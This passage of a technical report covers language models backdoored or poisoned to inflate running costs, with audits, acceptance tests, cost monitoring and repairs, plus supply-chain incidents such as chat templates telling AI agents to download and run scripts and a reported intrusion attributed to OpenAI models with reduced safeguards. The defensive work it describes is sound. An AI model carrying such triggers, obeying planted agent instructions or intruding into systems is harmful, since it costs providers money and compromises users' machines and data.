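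AFTUNE should work well against FragToken and sponge poisoning, which alter the training answers and the training objective over many steps, but nobody seems to have tested this. The client would also have to specify the training data as token IDs, because if it specified only the text, a contractor could split the words into smaller tokens and still appear to have used the agreed data.

With a simple training method, the extra recording made fine-tuning two language models take 11 to 36% longer, depending on block size. With AdamW, which is more common, the overhead for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21% to 33% at the same block size. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 gigabytes.

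An audit cannot show that the agreed inputs were safe. AFTUNE assumes that the base model and the client's data can be trusted. So if 2% of the client's requests for brief summaries are poisoned, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, an honest contractor will plant the backdoor and pass the audit.

### An acceptance test

The provider can measure what the model costs to run, whatever the paperwork shows. In an acceptance test before any customer uses the delivered model, the provider runs it and the reference model on the same prompts and compares their costs.

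The two runs should differ only in the weights, so the provider has to use the same serving software, numerical precision, batch size, prompt template and sampling settings for both, and merge an adapter in both or in neither. It should also use the hardware that will run the service. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues stress that attacks on energy use and speed depend heavily on the network's architecture, the software around it and the machine. For example, a classifier that wastes energy on a zero-skipping chip may look normal on a developer's graphics card. Switching between the models every few minutes keeps a gradual change, such as the machine warming up, from affecting only one of them.

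The output cap should be higher in the test than in normal service. If both models often reach the cap, their token counts will look alike even if one would have written far more.

For each answer, the provider records the tokens generated, the characters of text, the time, the energy and whether the answer was right. Token counts alone can mislead, because one version of the denial-of-service attack slowed the model down while hardly adding any tokens. The combination of measurements helps to narrow down the cause:

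| Compared with the reference model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More tokens, same amount of text | The model splits words into smaller tokens |
| More tokens and more text | Longer answers or reasoning, whether planted or a side effect of honest fine-tuning |
| More time, same number of tokens | More work per token, or a difference in the setup |
| More energy, same time and output | Fewer zeros for the hardware to skip |

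In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording processor use, memory use and throughput (the number of requests completed in a given time). Throughput matters because a model can respond quickly to a single request and still serve fewer customers at full load.

A higher running cost does not prove tampering, but the provider may not need proof. It can write a limit into the contract, for example that the delivered model may use at most 1.1 times as much accelerator time as the base model on an agreed set of prompts. A model that exceeds the limit fails whatever the reason, unless better answers justify the extra time.

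### How many prompts the test needs

Some answers are naturally much longer than others, so a small test can show a difference that is only chance. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For two separate sets of answers, the number of prompts needed per model is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v / d)² ≈ 15.7 × (v / d)²

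where v is the standard deviation of the cost and d is the rise to be detected, both as fractions of the mean. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%.

If the standard deviation is 0.8 times the mean, detecting a 10% rise takes 15.7 × (0.8 / 0.1)², or about 1,000 prompts per model. Detecting a doubling takes only about 10, because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the rise.

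The figure of 10 is optimistic. The normal approximation is poor for so few answers, and a model that doubles the length of every answer also doubles the standard deviation, which raises the number needed to about 25. A hundred prompts would be a safer minimum and also cover more kinds of request.

For small rises, a provider can often use fewer than 1,000 prompts. Both models receive the same prompts, so the provider can compare their answers prompt by prompt instead of comparing overall averages. If the correlation between the models' answer lengths is 0.7, this reduces the number needed to 0.3 × 1,000, or about 300. Some models' answer lengths also vary less. In Feiglin and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of GPT-5's answer lengths was 0.55 of the mean, which would reduce the 1,000 to about 480 even without comparing prompt by prompt.

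Testing several measurements raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, a clean model has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of looking abnormal on at least one. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with new prompts and see whether the same measurement is high again.

### Testing without a reference model

When the supplier trained the model from scratch or will not name its base, the provider can still find substitutes for parts of the comparison.

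The re-encoding check for split words needs no reference model. To check time per token, a provider can compare the model with any trusted model of the same architecture and precision, even one trained on other data, because on ordinary hardware the work per token depends on the network's size and layout, not on the values of its weights. A model that takes much longer per token than the trusted one is worth investigating.

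Answer length is harder to judge. The provider can compare the model with several others of similar size and purpose, but clean models vary a great deal in length, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet did in Feiglin and colleagues' tests. This comparison could expose a model that always writes up to its length cap, but not one that writes 30% too much. If the supplier will hand over the training data, a better option is to screen out suspicious examples and fine-tune a trusted base model on the rest. This gives the provider its own reference model, though it requires a training run.

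When none of this is possible, the provider can compare the model's cost per correct answer with that of other models and choose the cheapest one that is good enough. This limits how much a tampered model can cost, but it does not reveal tampering.

### Why random prompts miss triggers

An acceptance test can detect a backdoor only if one of the test prompts contains its trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from such requests has a 90% chance of missing it. The provider would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger is a phrase that the attacker made up, it may never occur in ordinary requests.

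The average can also hide a trigger that does appear in the test. Suppose that normal answers average 325 tokens and one triggered answer has 16,384. That raises the average over 1,000 answers by 5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance when the standard deviation is 0.8 of the mean. But the triggered answer is about 50 times as long as the reference model's answer to the same prompt, so the provider should check the largest individual differences as well as the average.

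A provider is more likely to catch everyday triggers such as "briefly" if its tests include several ordinary wordings of each request. To find arbitrary trigger phrases, it needs a search like the one Li and colleagues developed for summaries. Even a partial search may be worthwhile, because scanning single tokens took them only minutes. Trying every token in the vocabulary with one easy question should similarly reveal a deadlock triggered by a single token, though nobody has tested this and it would take longer on a reasoning model.

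### Watching costs in service

Because some backdoors will pass the acceptance test, the provider should keep measuring after launch. For every request, it can log the digest of the model version, the input and output tokens, the accelerator time, the number of tool calls and whether the answer ended on its own or reached the cap. It can use these logs to calculate the cost per request for each version separately. A total monthly bill may hide a rise for weeks because it combines old and new models and also varies with traffic.

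A staged rollout makes the comparison fairer. The provider sends a small random share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions then get a similar mix of customers on the same day, so a difference in cost is likely to come from the model. If a service with 100,000 requests a day sends 1% of them to the new version, it has 1,000 requests to measure, roughly enough to detect a 10% rise in cost. If the new version costs 2.5 times as much, that day's bill rises by only 1.5%. Services with long conversations may have to assign whole customers instead of single requests. They then need more data, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other.

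Once the rollout is complete, the provider no longer has the old version for comparison, and changes in traffic can set off alerts. Suppose that 80% of requests are short questions averaging 200 output tokens and 20% are reports averaging 2,000, for an average of 560 tokens per request. If reports grow to 40% of requests, the average rises 64%, to 920, even though the model behaves as before.

To avoid that false alarm, the provider can calculate the average cost for each type of request and weight the results by each type's share of last month's requests. In the example, the adjusted average stays at 560. If the model had begun to write 10% more for both types, the adjusted average would rise to 616, regardless of the mix of requests. The adjustment fails if requests change within a type, such as when customers start asking for longer reports.

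The provider can compare the cost of live requests with the cost of a fixed set of test prompts. If only the cost of live requests rises, either the traffic has changed or something in it is triggering a backdoor. To distinguish the two, the provider can rerun the day's most expensive requests on the reference model. Hard questions should be expensive on both models, so a request that is expensive only on the deployed model may contain a trigger. This is probably the most practical way to find an unknown trigger, because the attacker, or a customer who included it by accident, has already sent it to the provider.

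Frequent tests need stricter thresholds, because a daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year for each measurement. The provider could instead require a high reading on several days in a row, or save urgent alerts for large jumps and review small ones once a month. The provider should still review small rises because, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn, they can add up to a substantial cost over a long period.

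### Total budgets and rollback

An output cap does not limit how often an agent calls the model. With a cap of 4,096 tokens per call, an agent that calls the model 50 times can write more than 200,000 tokens without exceeding the cap. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes attacks through an agent's tools that made the agent use more than 60,000 tokens on a task and increased costs by factors of hundreds.

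The provider therefore needs a total budget for each agent task as well as for each customer. The task budget should cover tokens, steps, running time and payments to outside services. When a task reaches its limit, the system can save the work and ask a person whether to continue. This wastes less than cutting off the task, because a customer whose task fails may start it again.

A provider can also check which customers are exhausting their budgets. A single customer who suddenly runs out may be sending triggers or may just have more work. If a new model costs 2.5 times as much on every request, all customers reach their limits after 40% of their usual work. Many complaints soon after a change of model therefore suggest that the model is the cause.

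Budgets and detectors can penalise honest customers whose requests need a lot of computation. PD3F, for example, shortens answers and delays requests from customers who appear to be attacking. Zhang and colleagues say its rule for unusual resource use can misclassify legitimate work, such as generating a long program. A provider can reduce the problem by setting different limits for different services and letting known customers request more.

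If costs jump and the cause is unclear, the quickest way to stop the loss is to roll back to the previous version. To do this, the provider must have kept the old weights and the matching tokenizer, templates and settings, preferably on the machines that will run them. In Kliukovkin's test with files the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's, starting another copy of the model took 11.7 seconds when the files were already on the machine and 40.7 minutes when the machine had to download them from storage. Rolling back also gives the provider time to investigate, as long as it preserves the suspect files and logs.

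### Replacing, retraining or fine-tuning

If a trusted publisher offers a clean version, replacing the model is the simplest and most reliable repair. The provider does not need to know the trigger or the method of attack. It does have to download the clean version and run another acceptance test, and it loses any specialised training in the tampered version.

To recover that training, the provider can fine-tune a trusted copy of the base model again. If the tampering came from poisoned examples, reusing them will plant the same backdoor again, so the provider first has to screen the data for overlong answers. If a contractor altered the weights or the training procedure instead, the original data may be clean, and the provider can repeat the fine-tuning itself or demand an audited training run.

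Further fine-tuning keeps what a tampered model has learned, but the planted behaviour often survives too, as it did in Raghuram and colleagues' sentiment model and Yi and colleagues' overthinking models. One likely reason is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Some backdoors are also designed to persist through continual fine-tuning, such as P-Trojan, which Jin and colleagues cite. Fine-tuning works much better when the defender knows roughly what the trigger is, as when Li and colleagues repaired their summarising models.

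Always-on behaviour may be easier to remove by ordinary training, because it appears in every answer and each clean example corrects it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with FragToken, one pass through the training data raised the average token inflation ratio from 1.00 to 2.39, and later passes added little. Training on canonical tokens might reverse the increase about as fast, but there seems to be no published test. Sponge poisoning is also always on, and repairing it took as much training as creating it, so FragToken may not be quick to repair.

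### Which defences have been tested

Zhang and colleagues' survey found that most methods for reducing language models' running costs aim at efficiency and fewer try to counter an attacker, as is also the case in work on reasoning. An efficiency method succeeds if it shortens the average answer, but an attacker can look for the answers it does not shorten. Defences for agents are largely unexplored. Zhang and colleagues call for treating a model's use of resources as something to protect, including the computation users never see in reasoning and tool calls.

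The table lists the main options for each of the six cases. "Tested" means researchers tried the measure on tampered models. "Expected" means the measure should work, or fail, because of how the attack operates. "Unknown" means there seems to be no relevant test. The last column covers only repairs to the delivered model, because replacing it with a trusted one should work in every case.

| Case | Check | Limit | Repair |
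|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with fewer zeros | Compare non-zero values with a reference model. Tested: clear for sponge poisoning, faint for SkipSponge | Set a maximum energy per image. Expected: stops large rises only | Retrain with a penalty on non-zero values. Tested: slow and sometimes incomplete |
| Language model that does not stop | Compare answer lengths without the trigger. Tested: unreliable | Output cap. Tested: bounds each answer | Fine-tune on clean data. Unknown |
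| Reasoning model that overthinks | Compare reasoning lengths without the trigger. Tested: often shows little | Reasoning budget. Tested for the deadlock, expected for padding | Fine-tune on clean data. Tested: 100 examples failed |
| Summaries that grow with a trigger | Search for the trigger. Tested: caught 193 of 200 poisoned models | Output cap. Expected: little help | Retrain with the recovered phrase. Tested: works for neutral triggers |
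| More tokens for the same text | Re-encode the text and compare. Tested: large, clear difference | Allow only canonical tokens. Unknown for tampered models | Fine-tune on canonical tokens. Unknown |
| Hidden second task | Screen the training data. Tested: works, but lowers accuracy | Rate limits. Expected: bound the loss per account | Fine-tune on clean data. Unknown |

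## How the threat compares with other model supply-chain risks

A provider that runs someone else's model also risks malicious software in the files, hidden changes to the model's answers or actions, and leaks of private data. Attackers already spread malicious software through model hubs. Most of the evidence on the other two risks, and on raised running costs, comes from research experiments.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face in 2026

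In May 2026, one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face contained software that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

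The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

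Other attacks only require somebody to load a model. Many new models come with their own Python code because a configuration file cannot describe an unusual design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. Hugging Face's loading software is supposed to block this code unless the user explicitly allows it.

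*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways around this safeguard in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio. Developers install it nearly 200,000 times a day. Diffusers checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run its code. The flaws had severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the two they found. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), which covers one of those two, lists a proof of concept but no known attacks.

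Zaban and Shani also describe an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models. If an intruder did change them, a provider might download a tampered model as its reference, so keeping a copy of the reference model is safer than downloading it again for each test.

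*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the broadest search for malicious models so far. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün points out that, despite the title, this figure counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

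All five were language models in the GGUF format. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. The attacker had also altered the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. The template made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. In the other three models, the template contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

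ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes a trojan that stole passwords and mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. The trojan could therefore raise a victim's computing costs, but in a different way from a tampered model, because a separate program used the extra electricity and the attacker received the coins.

The attacker first uploaded the two trojan models with harmless templates and replaced the templates a few days later. A provider that had approved the first version and then updated automatically would have received the dangerous template. Pinning the first version would have prevented this, although that file already contained the trojan. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one model still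 available on Ollama, another download service, where it had 173 downloads.

### What file scanners can see

File scanners work best on code. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can run code while a file loads. A scanner can list the functions a pickle file calls and flag dangerous ones. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) monitored more than 705,000 Hugging Face models with a scanner that also traced what the code did, and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. The rate in Düzgün's scan was one in 650,000. The two scans had different targets, so these rates do not show that malicious models have become rarer.

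Attackers can also hide code from a scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models with deliberately broken pickle files. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break and missed the dangerous code before it, which Python would still have run. The models seem to have been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

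Safer file formats avoid much of this problem. Safetensors, for example, stores only the model's numbers, and its loading software rejects a file with extra data at the end. Zhao and colleagues also rated GGUF as secure because it does not run code when a model loads. The November attacks were consistent with that rating, because nothing happened until a person or an agent ran a command. But the rest of the loading software can still have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine learning library.

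Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the November models, according to ThreatRoundup. File size may be one reason. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to the company's documentation, and many language models are larger.

A person could still have found the hidden instructions by reading the templates. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* explains that a chat template is readable text and always follows the same rules, so anyone who inspects it can spot an added condition.

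Weights cannot be read in this way. A model can contain 8 billion numbers, and usually no single one means "write a long answer". The most direct way to learn what the weights do is to run the model. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) argue in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that safe formats and scanners protect only the loading of a model, and that a model that loads safely can still cause harm when it runs.

Düzgün's free tool for checking GGUF files has the same limit. It can remove a hidden program and rebuild the file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any tampering in them that raises running costs would remain. Researchers have also trained models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after conversion to GGUF, so a provider should test the converted copy it will run, even if the original weights passed.

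### Backdoors that change answers or leak data

Some backdoors make a model give a wrong or harmful answer when a trigger is present. In a chatbot, the damage depends on whether somebody believes the answer. An agent can do damage directly, because it can change files, send messages or spend money. Haryati and Zychlinski review several experiments in which agents worked normally until a trigger made them take a harmful action. They also cite evidence that such hidden behaviour can survive later safety training.

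These backdoors are harder to notice in service than higher running costs. A provider can log costs automatically, but it can tell whether an answer was right only if a person or another system checks it. If a model gives bad advice to one customer in 10,000, the provider may not find out until the customer has acted on the advice.

Altered models can leak private data in at least two ways. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare a pretrained model to steal the data that a later user fine-tunes it on. A tampered agent can also send out passwords or keys it finds while working. Haryati and Zychlinski built such an agent and tested defences against it. Planting fake secrets and logging outgoing connections exposed the leak, and allowing connections only to approved destinations blocked it.

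In both cases the loss can far exceed the cost of running the model. A stolen key may give access to a company's customer records, and replacing the model does not get the records back. Raised running costs are easier to limit. If the provider with the $100,000 monthly bill deploys a model that costs 2.5 times as much to run and notices after half a month, it has lost about $75,000. A spending limit would have reduced that loss, and rolling back to the old model prevents further losses.

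The table compares the four risks.

| | Raised running costs | Malicious code in files | Changed answers or actions | Leaked private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it harms | The provider's budget and capacity | The computer and whatever it can reach | People who rely on the answers, and systems an agent controls | People and companies whose data leaks |
| When it acts | On every request, or on a trigger | When someone loads the model or runs a script | Usually on a trigger | During use, or after fine-tuning on private data |
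| What the attacker gains | Often nothing directly | Passwords, money, remote control | Influence over a decision or action | Data to use or sell |
| What file scanners see | Nothing in the weights | Known kinds of malicious code | Nothing in the weights | Nothing in the weights |
| How large the loss can be | Up to the spending limit, plus lost service | Everything the computer can reach | Depends on what the model is allowed to do | The value of the data, plus legal costs |
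| How reversible it is | Replacing the model stops the loss | Rebuilding the computer stops the attack but does not recover stolen data | Replacing the model does not undo past actions | Nobody can recall the data |

A supplier with the same access to a model's weights can attempt any of these except malicious code, which requires access to the files around the weights. A provider's cost logs may also help against the other risks. For instance, a model has to generate extra tokens to make hidden tool calls, though a single short call would be hard to spot among normal variation.

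### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the threat

None of the main public classifications seems to have a separate category for models altered to cost more to run. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, covers parts of the threat in three entries of its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. "Supply Chain" includes risks from third-party models, and "Data and Model Poisoning" includes hidden behaviour planted during training. "Unbounded Consumption" includes attempts to run up a victim's bill, but mainly covers excessive requests from users.

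MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The "Cost Harvesting" technique in ATLAS covers useless or computationally expensive requests, including sponge examples. ATLAS lists the compromise of a supplied model as a separate technique, so an incident report would need to cite both techniques to describe cost tampering. ThreatRoundup classifies the November trojan's Monero mining as "Compute Hijacking" in ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of attacks on computer systems. That label fits an attacker who uses the victim's machines for their own work, but not a model that only wastes computation.

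The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups attacks by their goal in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Wrong answers fall under "integrity", data leaks fall under "privacy", and raised running costs fit best under "availability", which concerns whether users can get timely and reliable service. NIST says an attacker can reduce availability by poisoning data, altering a model's weights or sending requests that use excessive energy or time. Sponge poisoning also causes excessive energy use, but it does so by altering the weights.

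### When an API provider inflates its customers' bills

A customer who uses a model through someone else's service, or API, faces the reverse risk, because a dishonest provider can earn more by reporting extra tokens or making the model write more.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how providers could overstate the number of tokens they bill for. Many services charge for a model's reasoning but hide it, so customers cannot count the tokens themselves. The researchers tested three methods for auditing such bills and found ways to cheat all of them. In the worst case, a provider could inflate the number of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% without detection, turning a $100 charge into one of about $1,569. Even when customers could see the reasoning, a provider could overstate the count by about 51%, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens.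 The audits failed largely because they relied on evidence from the provider. The researchers do not accuse any company of overstating its counts.

Falsely reporting token counts adds little to the provider's own running costs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a provider that counts tokens honestly but secretly makes the model write more. The provider pays for the extra computation and recovers the cost from the customer. The researchers tested five ways to do this, ranging from a hidden instruction to fine-tuning, on four open models. Each method made answers at least 10.2 times as long on every model, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points.

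The largest increase was 720-fold, in a test that used science questions with very short answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, an increase that large is possible only if normal answers average fewer than six tokens, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

Chen and colleagues also designed an audit that needs no help from the provider. The customer sends 20 questions, and separately sends each one again with a request for a longer answer. With an honest provider, the second answer should be much longer. If the provider has already lengthened the first answer, the request should add less. Both interventions make the end-of-sequence token less likely, and the first usually has most of the effect. Each question then gets a score:

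- 0 if the request makes the answer more than 60% longer
- 1 if the answer grows by 60% or less
- 2 if the answer does not grow

The audit adds the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. In tests on the four open models, the average false-alarm rate stayed below 2%, although it reached 7.3% for one model with a common system prompt.

The researchers then audited 15 third-party services that offered GPT models and flagged seven. Six of the seven scored 3 out of 6, the lowest score that gets a service flagged, and the other scored 4. Two questions are enough to give a service a score of 3, if one answer does not grow and another grows too little.

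If the false-alarm rate were 2% for these services too, the audit would flag an average of 0.3 out of 15 honest services, so chance would poorly explain the seven alarms. But the researchers calibrated and tested the audit on open models, and the newer GPT models may respond less to a request for more detail. The results give some reason to suspect this, since all four services that advertised GPT-4o mini scored 0, while the audit flagged seven of the ten that advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models. Running the same audit on those models through OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the model or the third-party provider is responsible.

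Chen and colleagues state that an alarm does not prove deliberate manipulation, and they do not name the services. A flagged provider could itself be a victim, because the audit could give the same result if the provider hosts a model that an upstream supplier trained to write long answers.

The audit would probably miss a model that splits words into smaller tokens. Suppose an answer normally grows from 100 tokens to 200 when the customer asks for more detail. If the model uses 2.5 times as many tokens for the same text, the answer grows from 250 to 500. The increase is still 100%, so the question scores 0.

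### Motives and real-world evidence

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone tampering with a model to raise its running costs. The attackers in the incidents above wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of computers. Chen and colleagues' results, the nearest thing to evidence from live services, concern providers that may be overcharging customers.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Düzgün's scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have found cost tampering in the weights. A provider that notices a high bill may assume the model is inefficient and replace it without investigating. But many people measure the speed and answer length of popular models. If one of those models cost 2.5 times as much to run as its original on every request, somebody would probably have noticed. A small increase, or one that depends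 on a trigger, could more easily go unreported.

A competitor might tamper with a model as sabotage, to drain a rival's budget or slow down its service. But someone who uploads a model to a public hub cannot choose who deploys it. A contractor can target a particular victim, but the victim knows who the contractor is. Flooding the service with requests is a simpler way to cause a short disruption.

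A supplier that also sells computation has a clearer financial motive. In the example above, the tampered model adds $150,000 a month to the provider's bill. If the supplier rents out the machines at a hypothetical 20% profit margin, it gains $30,000 a month. But it risks losing the customer, and a large cloud company would risk its reputation for a small addition to its revenue. The supplier could sell the same extra computation more safely by persuading the customer to use a larger model.

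An outsider might instead want to use someone else's model for free, but the savings from hijacking a classifier are usually small.

Criminals who want money have better options than tampering with models to raise their running costs. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026. The attackers set up 3,501 pages on Hugging Face and linked them to GitHub repositories that offered game-cheating tools. Victims who followed the instructions installed software that stole their passwords and other login details. The attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours, and the researchers who found the campaign think the attackers expected the pages to last only a few days.

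That campaign required no machine learning, and the attackers could immediately use or sell what they stole. Someone who tampers with a model to raise its running costs has to prepare a model good enough for a company to adopt, then wait for the company to deploy it. Even then, the attacker makes money from the victim's loss only by selling the computation. Cryptocurrency mining is more profitable for criminals because they keep what the victim's machines produce.

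Cost tampering is easy for a dishonest supplier to deny. A trojan in a model file is strong evidence of a crime, but a supplier can defend a long-winded model as thorough. This makes the threat more plausible from a known business partner with something to sell than from an anonymous criminal. A provider should be most careful when the company that prepares the model also earns money from running it. The provider can remove much of the incentive to tamper by renting the machines from someone else or agreeing a fixed price per completed request.
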